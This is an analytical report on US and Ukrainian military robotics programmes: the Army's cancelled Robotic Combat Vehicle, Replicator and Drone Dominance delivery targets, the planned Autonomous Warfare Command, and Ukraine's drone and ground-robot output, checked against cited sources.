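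It is too early to judge Carter's guess about the 2030s, and the result will depend partly on what counts as a robot. The British Army could buy 30,000 robots fairly cheaply if each hand-launched drone counts as one, but if Carter meant machines that each do a soldier's job, the army would need something that neither the American nor the Russian army had managed to build when he spoke.

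## The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, 2018 to 2026

When Carter gave his interview in November 2020, the US Army was two years into a second attempt to put robots among its fighting vehicles. Soldiers inside a crewed vehicle would control the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) as it scouted ahead and guarded the flanks of the crewed vehicles. The Army risked far less money on the RCV than on Future Combat Systems. It stopped work on the RCV in May 2025, about three years before the first unit was due to receive the vehicles.

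### The dates in the 2017 strategy

In March 2017 the Army published a strategy for robotic and autonomous systems with goals for three periods. C4ISRNet's *Robots are here to stay in the Army says report* (2017) gives these as 2017–2020, 2021–2030 and 2031–2040. In an October 2016 draft, the Army had called the first group of goals "realistic", the second "feasible" and the third "visionary". The "realistic" goals were only partly funded.

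The Army could hardly fail to meet most of its goals for 2020. It said it would invest in automated supply convoys and pursue robots that carry soldiers' equipment, and it could do both without delivering anything.

Two scenes set in 2025 are easier to check. In the first, from the U.S. Army's *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*, soldiers patrol a city on foot with a robot that carries their rucksacks. The Army ordered 624 of these carriers in 2019, and Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* counts their first version as progress. But 624 is far too few for every infantry squad to have one, so at best the scene came true for some units.

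In the second scene, an American brigade rushes to defend an ally in April 2025, and driverless trucks following a crewed lead truck haul its supplies 700 miles. Following a leader along a road is among the easiest things a robot vehicle can do. Yet the Army's 2024 trial of robotic trucks on Saudi highways did not go as planned, according to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024). The Army missed the scene's 2025 date and was still testing prototypes for supply work in late 2026, although the scene was an illustration and not a commitment.

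The most relevant goal in the Army's draft strategy, which is not yet due, was to introduce unmanned combat vehicles that could cross rough ground in battle between 2021 and 2030. In the draft, the Army called off-road driving the greatest technological challenge for such vehicles. The first ones could be remotely controlled or semi-autonomous, and the Army did not expect full autonomy before the 2030s. It also intended to keep a human in or on the loop of every system.

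### Three robots and a new troop carrier

In January 2019 the Army drew up a plan for three sizes of RCV (Congressional Research Service, *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*, 2021).

| Version | Weight in tons | Transport | Planned weapons | Attitude to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 10 | One per helicopter | Limited, such as anti-tank missiles | Expendable |
| Medium | 10–20 | One per C-130 | Able to defeat light and medium armour | More survivable than the light version |
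| Heavy | 20–30 | Two per C-17 | Able to defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle | As survivable as a crewed vehicle |

The medium RCV had to fit in a C-130. The same requirement had badly compromised the crewed vehicles of Future Combat Systems, but it was more reasonable for a robot, which has no crew to protect and needs much less armour. The heavy RCV would have lost some of that advantage, and the Army concentrated on the two smaller versions.

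In January 2020 the Army picked QinetiQ to build four light prototypes and Textron to build four medium ones. The plan was for a company of soldiers to test them at the end of 2021 and for the Army to decide in 2023 how to proceed. By March 2021 the Army had moved the test to the summer of 2022 and planned to decide on full development of the light version in fiscal 2023 and of the medium version in fiscal 2024. Major Cory Wallace, who led the work on requirements, spoke of fielding the final version "as soon as 2028", according to MilitarySpot's *Soldiers stress test the robotic combat vehicles*.

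The RCV would operate alongside a crewed vehicle, the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, which would replace the Bradley, the tracked troop carrier the Army has used since the 1980s. "Optionally manned" meant that soldiers could also operate the vehicle remotely with nobody on board. The Army started the Bradley replacement programme in 2018 and wanted to equip a first unit in 2025.

Pentagon officials warned in 2018 that the Army's schedule, which had a target date of 2025, was risky. GAO's *Next Generation Combat Vehicles* (2020) reports that the Army's contracting officials acknowledged the risk but planned around the dates their leaders had set. In January 2020 the Army withdrew its request for bids, admitting that its requirements and timetable had together "overwhelmed industry's ability to respond".

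### What soldiers found in the trials

The Army held the first soldier trial of the RCV at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Soldiers in two converted Bradleys controlled four older troop carriers that the Army had fitted out as stand-in robots, according to Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*.

The radio link reached a little over a kilometre on flat ground, and dense forest made it much harder to extend the range. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, hoped that small drones tethered to the vehicles could relay the signal and extend it to 1,500 or 2,000 metres "on a good day". AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* reports his argument that this would be enough, because platoons fight fairly close together and a robot two kilometres ahead would give a commander time to decide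 before the enemy could. That seems right for scouting. The robot would also spare the soldiers behind it the first ambush, but at two kilometres they would still be within range of many tank guns and anti-tank missiles.

The robots could drive themselves to a point marked on a map and mostly stay out of ditches, but they still had trouble judging the ground. Jeffrey Langhout, who ran the Army's vehicle research centre, said that no sensor could tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep. The human operators, watching a screen, could not feel the wheels sink into sand or the vehicle start to tip, as a soldier driving a Humvee can. Operators also wanted to hear the robot, in case it was making a noise that would give it away.

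Software that picked out possible targets worked when the robot stood still, but the Army had not yet worked out how to use it on the move. The machine gun also needed better stabilization on rough ground. Russia had run into a similar problem with the Uran-9's cannon.

Coffman called the trial "100 percent successful" because the Army had learned from it. That is a sensible way to judge an experiment, but any result would have met his standard, so his verdict doesn't show whether the vehicle was on schedule.

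Engineers kept working on the radios, and field-tested them in May 2021 (U.S. Army, *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications*, 2021). The link was still a weak point three years later, when Breaking Defense (2024) noted how easily it could break. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, Coffman's successor, said that a robot has to be a certain distance ahead of its controllers to be tactically useful, and that this distance changes with the terrain.

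The 2022 company-level trial at Fort Hood, Texas, was the largest ground-robot experiment in the Army's history, according to the U.S. Army's *1–7 Cav Support Army Senior Leaders With Robotic Vehicles’ Decision Making* (2022). Inside Defense had reported a plan for 12 robots or stand-ins, four of each size, and six control vehicles. The planned ratio of two robots to each control vehicle was the same as in 2020.

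In later exercises, a platoon again used two control vehicles for four robots, and soldiers concluded that they needed a third. The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* reports that the next unit had three during a September rotation at the National Training Center in California.

That platoon had four robots and three control vehicles, so 57 percent of its vehicles were unmanned. An army of such platoons would have exceeded Congress's old goal of one-third. But a soldier controlled each robot remotely, and the platoon needed more crewed vehicles than planned. The Army hoped better software would eventually let one operator handle several robots.

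### From three versions to one, and then none

In August 2023 the Army's acquisition chief said the service would focus on the light RCV and defer the medium one. By March 2024 it had settled on a single vehicle with some features of the medium version. The Army planned to decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip a first unit in fiscal 2028. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that four companies, McQ, Textron, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense, shared $24.7 million to compete for the work.

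The driving software was less ready than the vehicles. The Army had developed its own, the Robotic Technology Kernel. Companies complained that the Army was too attached to it when it could buy a commercial product, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. But even the Army's optimists conceded that the Kernel was not ready and that soldiers could use the first robots only for limited missions.

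Commercial products did not solve the problem either. After the Army assessed off-road driving software in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think" (Congressional Research Service, *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*, 2025, an update of the 2021 report). That November, Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, said the technology was "not that great" and required "a lot of interventions where the soldier has to step in" (Minadeo, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*, 2024).

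In early March 2025, industry sources heard that Textron had won the RCV competition with its Ripsaw M3, a tracked vehicle with a flat deck for interchangeable equipment. Around the same time, Army leaders put the RCV on a list of possible cuts, because the Pentagon wanted to move 8 percent of the budget to higher priorities. The Army never awarded the contract. On May 1, its secretary and chief of staff announced that they would cancel programmes that were dated, late, overpriced or hard to maintain. Their letter did not name the RCV, but three Army sources told Breaking Defense that the programme would not go ahead.

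One of the sources explained that the Army still needed robotic combat vehicles but did not want to commit to a single company "and pay almost $3 million per copy". The Army wanted to reopen the competition and combine the best vehicles and software from several firms. In *AUSA 2026*, Cazalet (2026) also names cost as a main reason and adds that the Army now evidently preferred wheels to tracks, perhaps because wheeled vehicles are cheaper to buy and maintain.

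The price alone does not explain the decision. In 2004 the Army had expected to pay about $5 million, before weapons and sensors, for each Armed Robotic Vehicle, which was roughly the same weight as the light RCV. But by 2025 much cheaper ground robots were working in Ukraine. A $3 million vehicle is also harder to justify if soldiers have to keep taking over the controls. Nobody in the Army has said on record that poor autonomy was the reason for the halt, though, so its influence can only be inferred.

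Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the cancellation "a real mistake" at a hearing, according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. She had a local interest because the Textron subsidiary that developed the Ripsaw is based in Maine. The Congressional Research Service thought "cancelling" was too strong a word, because the Army seemed to be looking for a cheaper way to get the same thing. Three months later, seven years after starting on the RCV, the Army was again collecting ideas for prototypes. Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* reported that it had asked companies about a commercial ground robot for a "limited operational assessment".

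The program to replace the Bradley survived, and in 2023 the Army chose General Dynamics and American Rheinmetall to build competing prototypes. It also renamed the vehicle XM30, dropping "Optionally Manned" from the title. American Rheinmetall delivered its prototype in September 2026, and by October soldiers were trying it out after initial safety tests (Ceder 2026, *The Lynx XM30 is making its case*). No unit has the XM30 yet, so the Army has missed its original 2025 target by at least a year. The delay will grow because the Army still has to pick a winner and start production.

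### Robot units and new purchases in 2026

General Randy George, the Army's previous chief of staff, set up an experimental battalion of about 600 soldiers to fight with drones and robots. In August 2026 the Army said it was phasing the battalion out so that the unit could "refocus on its core warfighting tasks as an airborne infantry battalion". The battalion first had to take part in an exercise in Germany and report what it had learned.

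TechRadar's *US Army is phasing out its futuristic drone and robot assault battalion* repeats the statement, which was originally given to the Wall Street Journal. The article identifies the unit as the 3rd Battalion of the 504th Parachute Infantry Regiment, in the 173rd Airborne Brigade. That is probably a mistake, because the 504th belongs to the 82nd Airborne Division and the 173rd draws its infantry from the 503rd.

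Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told the Journal that any setback to George's work would be "deeply regretful and dangerous". The Army replied that it remained committed to drones. In October its acting chief, General Christopher LaNeve, renamed the Futures and Concepts Command, which plans the future force, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Sampson (2026), in *LaNeve to industry*). That month the Army also ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026), only two months after it had decided to disband its existing robot force. Neither the new name nor the order is much help in forecasting until the Army says how many units it wants, with what equipment and by when.

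The purchases are more concrete and mostly for supply work. Under Project Sustainment, the Army is testing several robot vehicles that could deliver supplies. American Rheinmetall won one of the contracts, for hybrid-powered vehicles (Singsit (2026), in *American Rheinmetall to deliver hybrid‑powered UGVs to US Army*). AM General is offering a driverless Humvee. Many of the competing designs are "skateboards", flat wheeled platforms that can carry cargo, a drone launcher or a gun. Other programmes cover breaching obstacles and distributing fuel. The Army also planned to test supply robots in the cold at Camp Ripley, Minnesota (Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

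The Marine Corps has gone further than the RCV program did. In June 2026 it was pursuing a $20 million production contract for ground vehicles that Seck (2026) describes as fully autonomous in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*. The order is small, since $20 million would buy six or seven vehicles at the RCV's reported price.

The Pentagon scheduled a joint demonstration of ground robots, GroundBreaker 1, for mid-October at Camp Grafton in North Dakota. Service members would try companies' machines in "realistic field conditions", and the companies with the best machines could win prototype contracts. The Pentagon also wanted to add ground robots to an online marketplace where units could already find drones and unmanned boats, but the ground section was still "under development" in August (Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground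 vehicle demo*).

### What the Army repeated and what it changed

The Army clearly managed its money better on the RCV than on Future Combat Systems, which had cost $21.8 billion in 2020 dollars by the time it ended, by GAO's count. The Army requested $84.45 million for the RCV in fiscal 2022, and at that rate it would have taken more than 250 years to spend as much. It also let soldiers try stand-in vehicles before it settled on a design, and it stopped before production. According to GAO, officials wanted the chance to "fail fast". The program still took seven years, but the Army had not made 14 other systems depend on the robot's success.

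The Army never published how many RCVs it would buy, so the only target that can be checked is a first unit in fiscal 2028. That date is still in the future, but the RCV programme no longer exists, and a forecaster should count the target as missed unless one of the new projects produces an armed robot unusually quickly.

The RCV is better evidence about ground robots than Future Combat Systems was. Most of the Future Combat Systems robots were cancelled in 2009 along with a much larger programme that had other problems. The RCV had its own programme and relatively modest technical requirements, and the war in Ukraine made robots look urgent, but the Army still did not get it into production. The National Research Council's most optimistic dates implied that an autonomous Wingman, with a similar job, might reach units in about 2018. The Army planned to field the RCV ten years later, mainly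 under remote control.

Driving off-road and keeping the radio link were the main technical problems both times. In 2002 and 2003 a human had to step in about once every two kilometres. In 2024 Dean spoke of "a lot of interventions" but gave no distance, so his remark does not show how much the driving improved in two decades. It must have improved somewhat, since the later robots could find their own way to a marked point, but the Army still thought it inadequate.

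The new supply robots have an easier job than the RCV because they don't have to find and fight an enemy, but they still have to cross the same ground. The Pentagon wants the robots at GroundBreaker 1 to avoid obstacles by themselves and handle any terrain. Croxton (2026) notes in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys.

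## Replicator and the Pentagon's drone targets since 2023

The Pentagon set out to buy cheap, expendable machines in bulk well before the Army gave up on the RCV. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative on August 28, 2023. *DOD's Replicator Program* (Greenwalt 2023), presented to Congress that October, quotes her promise to field "attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" and to do so "within the next 18-to-24 months". "Attritable" means cheap enough that a commander can accept losing the machine, and the domains included air, land and sea. Her deadline fell between late February and late August 2025, a much shorter timeline than the ten and fifteen years Congress had allowed for its one-third goals.

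Hicks wanted large numbers of drones to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. She admitted that her goal was "easier said than done", according to The War Zone. Scharre (2023), in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, told a congressional hearing that the plan was bold but necessary, because American weapons were becoming more expensive and fewer in number. Greenwalt testified at the same hearing that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timetable except in very limited circumstances.

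Replicator started slowly. On November 30, 2023, three months into the program's 24-month schedule, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was still preparing to ask companies for unmanned systems (Defense Innovation Unit, 2023).

### Hundreds by the deadline

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes the programme's funding and equipment. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes in fiscal 2023, secured another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. It confirmed four choices by name: the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it, and three small aircraft, the Altius-600, the Ghost-X and the C-100. It also chose unmanned boats, reportedly an underwater vehicle called Dive-LD, and weapons for shooting down drones.

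These systems were cheap only compared with fighters and tanks. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?* gives the price of a Switchblade 600 as $170,000. At that price, the first two years' money would have bought about 2,900 of them, leaving nothing for boats, software or anything else. "Multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, so the budget was tight even before any delays.

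The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first part of Replicator, said at a Brookings Institution event that his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" before he left in the summer of 2025, and that there were "thousands more on contract". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports his remarks and similar figures from several current and former officials. The Congressional Research Service also reports that only hundreds had arrived, but it relies on one former official and links to the same Brookings event, so its figure probably isn't independent of Allen's.

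Allen's count may also miss the last few weeks before the deadline, but unless deliveries jumped then, the Pentagon fielded less than half the lowest number that fits Hicks's words.

The Pentagon refused to say how many drones Replicator had fielded in total. In late August 2025 an official from the Defense Innovation Unit called it a "prototype effort" that was now moving to the services. That is a much easier standard to meet, since a prototype effort can succeed without fielding thousands of drones. Hicks had said from the start that she also wanted to replicate the method of buying quickly, so her supporters can fairly claim some credit for later programmes. But she had also set a target for how many drones would be fielded and by when, and the Pentagon missed it.

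The 30 percent allowance that Fye and colleagues used would have given Replicator about seven more months, until late March 2026. The thousands of drones on contract may have arrived by then, but the Pentagon has not released a count that would show whether they had.

### Why Replicator fell short

The Pentagon would not discuss Replicator's status when the deadline passed, so accounts of its failures rely on outsiders. Production delays are the clearest cause. Allen said "thousands more" drones were "still rolling off the assembly line". This suggests that officials signed contracts too late or that factories were too slow, but not that the drones didn't work.

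It is less clear whether the Pentagon picked the wrong models. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation of Replicator in July 2024, and the Congressional Research Service asked whether the drones could fly far enough for the Pacific and cope with its weather. The doubt about range seems justified for at least two of them. Inside Unmanned Systems lists a range of 15.5 miles for the Ghost-X and 6.2 miles for the C-100, while the Taiwan Strait is at least 80 miles wide. Troops already on an island could use both, but someone would first have to transport the drones there.

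Software was another problem, because the Pentagon wanted Replicator drones from several companies to find and attack targets together. It hired seven companies to work on autonomy and control, and one official expected the second round of purchases to focus on software for collaboration. The Congressional Research Service thought swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves, would probably require further advances in AI or communications.

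The Army was still working on a simpler version of the problem in 2026. From May to August it ran Operation Jailbreak, asking companies to hack into one another's machines so that the machines could exchange data. According to Ceder (2026), in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*, the Army says the effort proved this was possible. But the participants had technical experts beside them, which a platoon under fire will not have.

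Software also determines whether Replicator delivered what Hicks had described. She wanted machines that would keep working when the enemy degraded or blocked their communications. A drone that needs a pilot's constant attention would not. Nobody has said publicly how many of the hundreds of drones could keep working under those conditions.

Secrecy probably hid the delays in deliveries more than it caused them. Officials withheld the list of systems to avoid helping China, and some members of Congress complained that they could not get information either. Companies that hoped to take part called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing", and secrecy can't have helped them plan.

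### A drone for every squad

Pete Hegseth set the next target on July 10, 2025, in Replicator's last weeks. In his Department of Defense memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), he said the department's approaches so far had "failed to field UAS [unmanned aircraft systems] at scale and speed". Replicator's results supported him, though he also had a political interest in criticizing his predecessors. He wrote that every squad would have "low-cost, expendable drones" by the end of 2026, with combat units in the Indo-Pacific receiving them first.

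Hegseth's memo does not limit its order to the Army, and its deadline of December 31, 2026, has not yet passed. Breaking Defense reported that the order covered only the Army and was due by the end of fiscal 2026, which was September 30. Inside Unmanned Systems also gave the end of the fiscal year as the deadline. A forecaster who relied on these reports would have closed the question three months early.

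Hegseth also made small drones easier to buy by letting colonels purchase them themselves and having the services treat them as consumable supplies, like ammunition. Treating drones as consumable makes progress harder to measure. If a squad receives a drone in October and crashes it into a target in November, the drone still counts as delivered, though the squad no longer has it. Congress avoided this problem in 2000 by counting only machines that could be recovered and used again.

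### Ordered, shipped and accepted

To equip the squads, the Pentagon created the Drone Dominance programme, which buys first-person-view (FPV) drones. An operator sees through the drone's camera and usually flies it straight into the target. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes a plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years, in four rounds. Companies would compete before each round in a trial called a Gauntlet. The first order would be for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, by July 2026, and the last for 150,000 at $2,300 each.

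The Drone Dominance programme publishes a delivery tracker, so its progress is far easier to check than Replicator's. In June 2026, Breaking Defense used the tracker to separate the drones that companies had shipped from those the military had inspected and accepted (*Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*). Roblin did another count in August (*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026).

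| Date | Ordered | Shipped or delivered | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for July 2026 | 30,000 | 30,000 | Not specified |
| June 2026 | 20,000 | 2,960 | 1,040 |
| August 25, 2026 | 22,320 | 13,440 | At least 2,000 of the delivered drones still awaiting inspection |

Officials gave a higher figure for orders than the tracker's 22,320. In June a deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit said, "We have ordered 30,000", in a statement published by the Department of War (the Pentagon's other name since September 2025), and the Drone Dominance Program's timeline lists the same number. By late August the Pentagon had received 45 percent of the first batch if it ordered 30,000 drones, or 60 percent if it ordered 22,320. Either way, it had missed its own schedule, which required companies to deliver half of their drones in two and a half months and the rest within four and a half.

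Only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything. Roblin blames a shortage of parts, mainly motors, batteries, chips and sensors. US law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese parts that go into the millions of drones Ukraine and Russia build each year, and few American or European factories make substitutes. Because the shortage affected nearly all 11 companies, spreading orders among them gave the Pentagon less protection than it would likely have given against the failure of one company.

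Roblin also points out that officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to encourage companies to build parts factories. If so, the schedule was meant to pressure industry, much as Warner's dates were meant to pressure the services. But the Pentagon backed this schedule with paid orders and rewarded speed, giving Neros, the first company to finish, a bonus order for 2,000 more drones.

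The drones have improved as their numbers have grown. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, held in late summer 2026, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the leading companies.

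Harper gives the programme's overall goal as more than 200,000 drones by 2027, well below the 340,000 in the original plan. The two figures may cover different periods, since two years from the first Gauntlet would end in early 2028. If the newer goal means deliveries by the end of 2027, companies would have to supply almost 12,000 drones a month from September 2026, nearly five times the average rate in the first round. The last Gauntlet is due in about September 2027, so if it follows the first round's schedule, its final drones would not arrive until early 2028. The Pentagon could meet the goal more easily if it counted orders rather than deliveries.

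Hegseth's promise of "tens of thousands" of drones in 2026 looks more achievable. Even with delays, companies would reach 22,320 by delivering the rest of the first order before the end of the year.

The tracker counts drones, not squads, so it is harder to tell whether every squad will have one. By a rough estimate, the Army and Marine Corps have a few thousand infantry squads, so 13,440 drones would be enough for several each, but not if every small team of mechanics or radio operators counts as a squad. A squad also cannot use a drone until somebody has inspected it, shipped it to the unit and trained an operator.

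None of this requires handing much control to the machine. An operator steers most of these drones all the way to the target. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes one exception, a version of the Shrike, the drone that won the first Gauntlet. Once the operator picks a target up to a kilometre away, this version can guide itself in, even if jamming cuts the link, which makes it a semi-autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms.

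### Counting drone defences as autonomous systems

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 "autonomous" and counter-drone systems to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in a single year for about $782 million. That total is several times Replicator's goal, but Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) lists more than 24,000 of the systems as defences against drones. The rest, about 6 percent of the total, were just over 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 unmanned boats and submarines.

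Some of the defences may also be drones, since one drone can stop another by ramming it, but the announcement does not list these separately from other equipment. The 1,400 attack drones and vessels are still an improvement on the hundreds that Replicator delivered to all commands in two years. They also went to a region where the United States had been at war with Iran, so commanders had an immediate use for them, as they had for the Predator and the bomb-disposal robots.

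### A $54.6 billion request and a new command

MeriTalk calls the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group essentially the successor to Replicator. A member of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) explained at a March hearing that the group leads on larger one-way attack drones, while Drone Dominance covers small FPV drones.

The group began with about $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much and more than the entire request for the Marine Corps, as The Cipher Brief points out. But nearly all the new money depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that in June, senators who control spending already doubted that another such bill for defence would pass.

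The number of drones the Pentagon could buy with the $54 billion it requested depends on the type. The money would buy about 320,000 drones at the price of a Switchblade, or about 1,800 at the $30 million target price of the Air Force's escort drones. A forecaster can't use the request as a target without knowing which machines the Pentagon intends to buy and how many.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to make this effort permanent. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

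The command's start-up funds, like the group's money, are meant to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage is in doubt, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. The command's legal position is a little better, because a Senate committee had already proposed in June to let the Pentagon create a similar one, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

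Some critics think the command would be a bad idea even if it were funded. Most American commands cover a region or a function, but the Senate's version would be organized around a type of tool. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues in an article carried by Common Dreams that many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, and that such technology "does not lend itself" to centralized control. This is a good argument about FPV drones, which a squad uses much as it uses grenades, but it is less convincing for long-range drones and robot boats, which several services may need to use together.

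### Whether short deadlines work better

| Target | Set in | Deadline | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator: "multiple thousands" fielded | August 2023 | August 2025 at the latest | Hundreds, summer 2025 |
| Drones for every squad | July 2025 | End of 2026 | No figure by squad |
| First Drone Dominance order: 30,000 | December 2025 | July 2026 | 13,440 delivered by August 25, 2026 |
| Drone Dominance: 340,000, later given as over 200,000 | December 2025 | 2027 or early 2028 | About 90,000 ordered or planned, by official figures |
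| Autonomous Warfare Command | September 2026 | October 1, 2027 | Not yet established |

Two of these deadlines have clearly passed, and the Pentagon missed both, but it came much closer than it had with the goals set in 2000, which yielded no qualifying aircraft or vehicles by their deadlines. Replicator produced hundreds of working machines, and the first Drone Dominance order was about half complete a month after it was due. Delays also threaten the new programmes less, because the Pentagon can buy from another FPV manufacturer if one fails, whereas the large robots of Future Combat Systems all depended on one navigation system.

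A short deadline does not by itself ensure that a target is met. The near-term targets that the military met, for drone patrols and bomb-disposal robots, were for machines already in production and use. Hicks announced her deadline before the Pentagon had chosen Replicator's systems, and Hegseth's programme ordered drones in bulk from an industry that could not get enough legal parts. The number of drones the military currently accepts each month is probably a better guide to whether such targets will be met than the deadline or the budget.

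The newer targets have both shorter deadlines and lower prices, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. They are also less demanding technically. Most FPV drones fly a few miles under an operator's control and destroy themselves, while Congress wanted aircraft that could penetrate air defences and return.

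## Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine is the main exception to the pattern of missed targets and slow deliveries. It built a few thousand FPV drones in 2022 and obtained about 3 million in 2025. Its armed forces received more FPV attack drones every two days in 2025 than the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme had received in total by late August 2026. Ukraine's ground robots now complete more than 30,000 missions a month. But people still steer almost all of these machines, so the war provides much more evidence about robotization than about handing decisions to machines.

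### Drones built and casualties caused

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) traces the rise of FPV drones to 2023, when the army was running short of artillery shells and needed a substitute.

| Year | Drones of all kinds | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No reliable total | A few thousand built |
| 2023 | About 600,000 built | No reliable total |
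| 2024 | About 2.2 million built | About 1.2 million received |
| 2025 | Over 4 million built | About 3 million received |
| 2026 | Over 7 million planned | Factory capacity for over 8 million |

Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, announced the 3 million FPV drones a week before the end of 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). He said this was almost two and a half times the previous year's number, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024. The deliveries he itemized add up to only 2.6 million, and he didn't explain the rest. The defence ministry is also the source for the 2025 total and the 2026 plan reported in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026).

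Ukrainian officials have an interest in impressing their allies and worrying Russia, so an outside check is useful. *Game of drones* (2025), by OSW, a Warsaw research centre that specializes in eastern Europe, draws on company data. Drone makers' revenue rose from just over 44 billion hryvnias in 2023 to as much as 100 billion in 2024, while the number of drones rose 3.7 times. These figures are consistent with very fast growth at falling prices, but they cannot confirm the totals. In 2024 the government contracted for 1.6 million drones of various types at an average of about $1,700 each.

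Russia has also increased its drone production. Vladimir Putin said Russian industry made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but this figure warrants at least as much caution as the Ukrainian ones.

OSW also reports that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, counting killed and wounded together. It took this range from a March 2025 New York Times article. The Times got the 70 percent figure from a Ukrainian member of parliament and the 80 percent figure, which applied only to some battles, from commanders. The best-known estimate described as independent is therefore an official one, given without a method.

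Other official percentages measure strikes or losses rather than casualties. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in December 2025 that drones made about 60 percent of all strikes on Russian targets. The security council credits FPV drones alone with 60 percent of the Russian army's losses. Neither figure can be converted into a share of casualties, because strikes can miss and losses can include empty trucks. It seems safe to say that drones cause most casualties, but a more precise estimate would be unwise.

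OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV drone strikes do not destroy their target, so a unit needs an average of 2.5 to five drones for each success. Armour stops some drones, and jamming stops many more. At $1,700 each, the drones are cheap enough for an army to accept this failure rate.

### What the ground robots do

Aerial drones created the demand for ground robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes a battlefield where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. A pickup truck taking water and ammunition to a trench may be destroyed on the way. Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that almost every Ukrainian brigade has therefore formed a company or battalion of ground robots.

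The robots carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. They also lay and clear mines, string barbed wire and move jamming equipment. Some carry machine guns or grenade launchers, and others drive into dugouts and explode. But the co-founder of Tencore, a leading manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 robots, said in July 2026 that the army used only "a very small number" in combat roles (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

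Ground robots in Ukraine have carried out more supply and evacuation missions in each successive month counted this year. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) lists the defence ministry's figures, which rise from 7,511 missions in January to 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August. The ministry counted 31,398 in October, or about 1,000 a day. That is slightly less than one a day for each kilometre of a 1,200-kilometre front.

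These counts come from an incentive scheme. Units log each successful mission in the army's battle-management software and earn points to spend on drones and other equipment. This encourages them to log every success, and perhaps to make two trips where one would do. The scheme gives them no reason to log failed missions, so the counts cannot show how many robots Ukraine loses.

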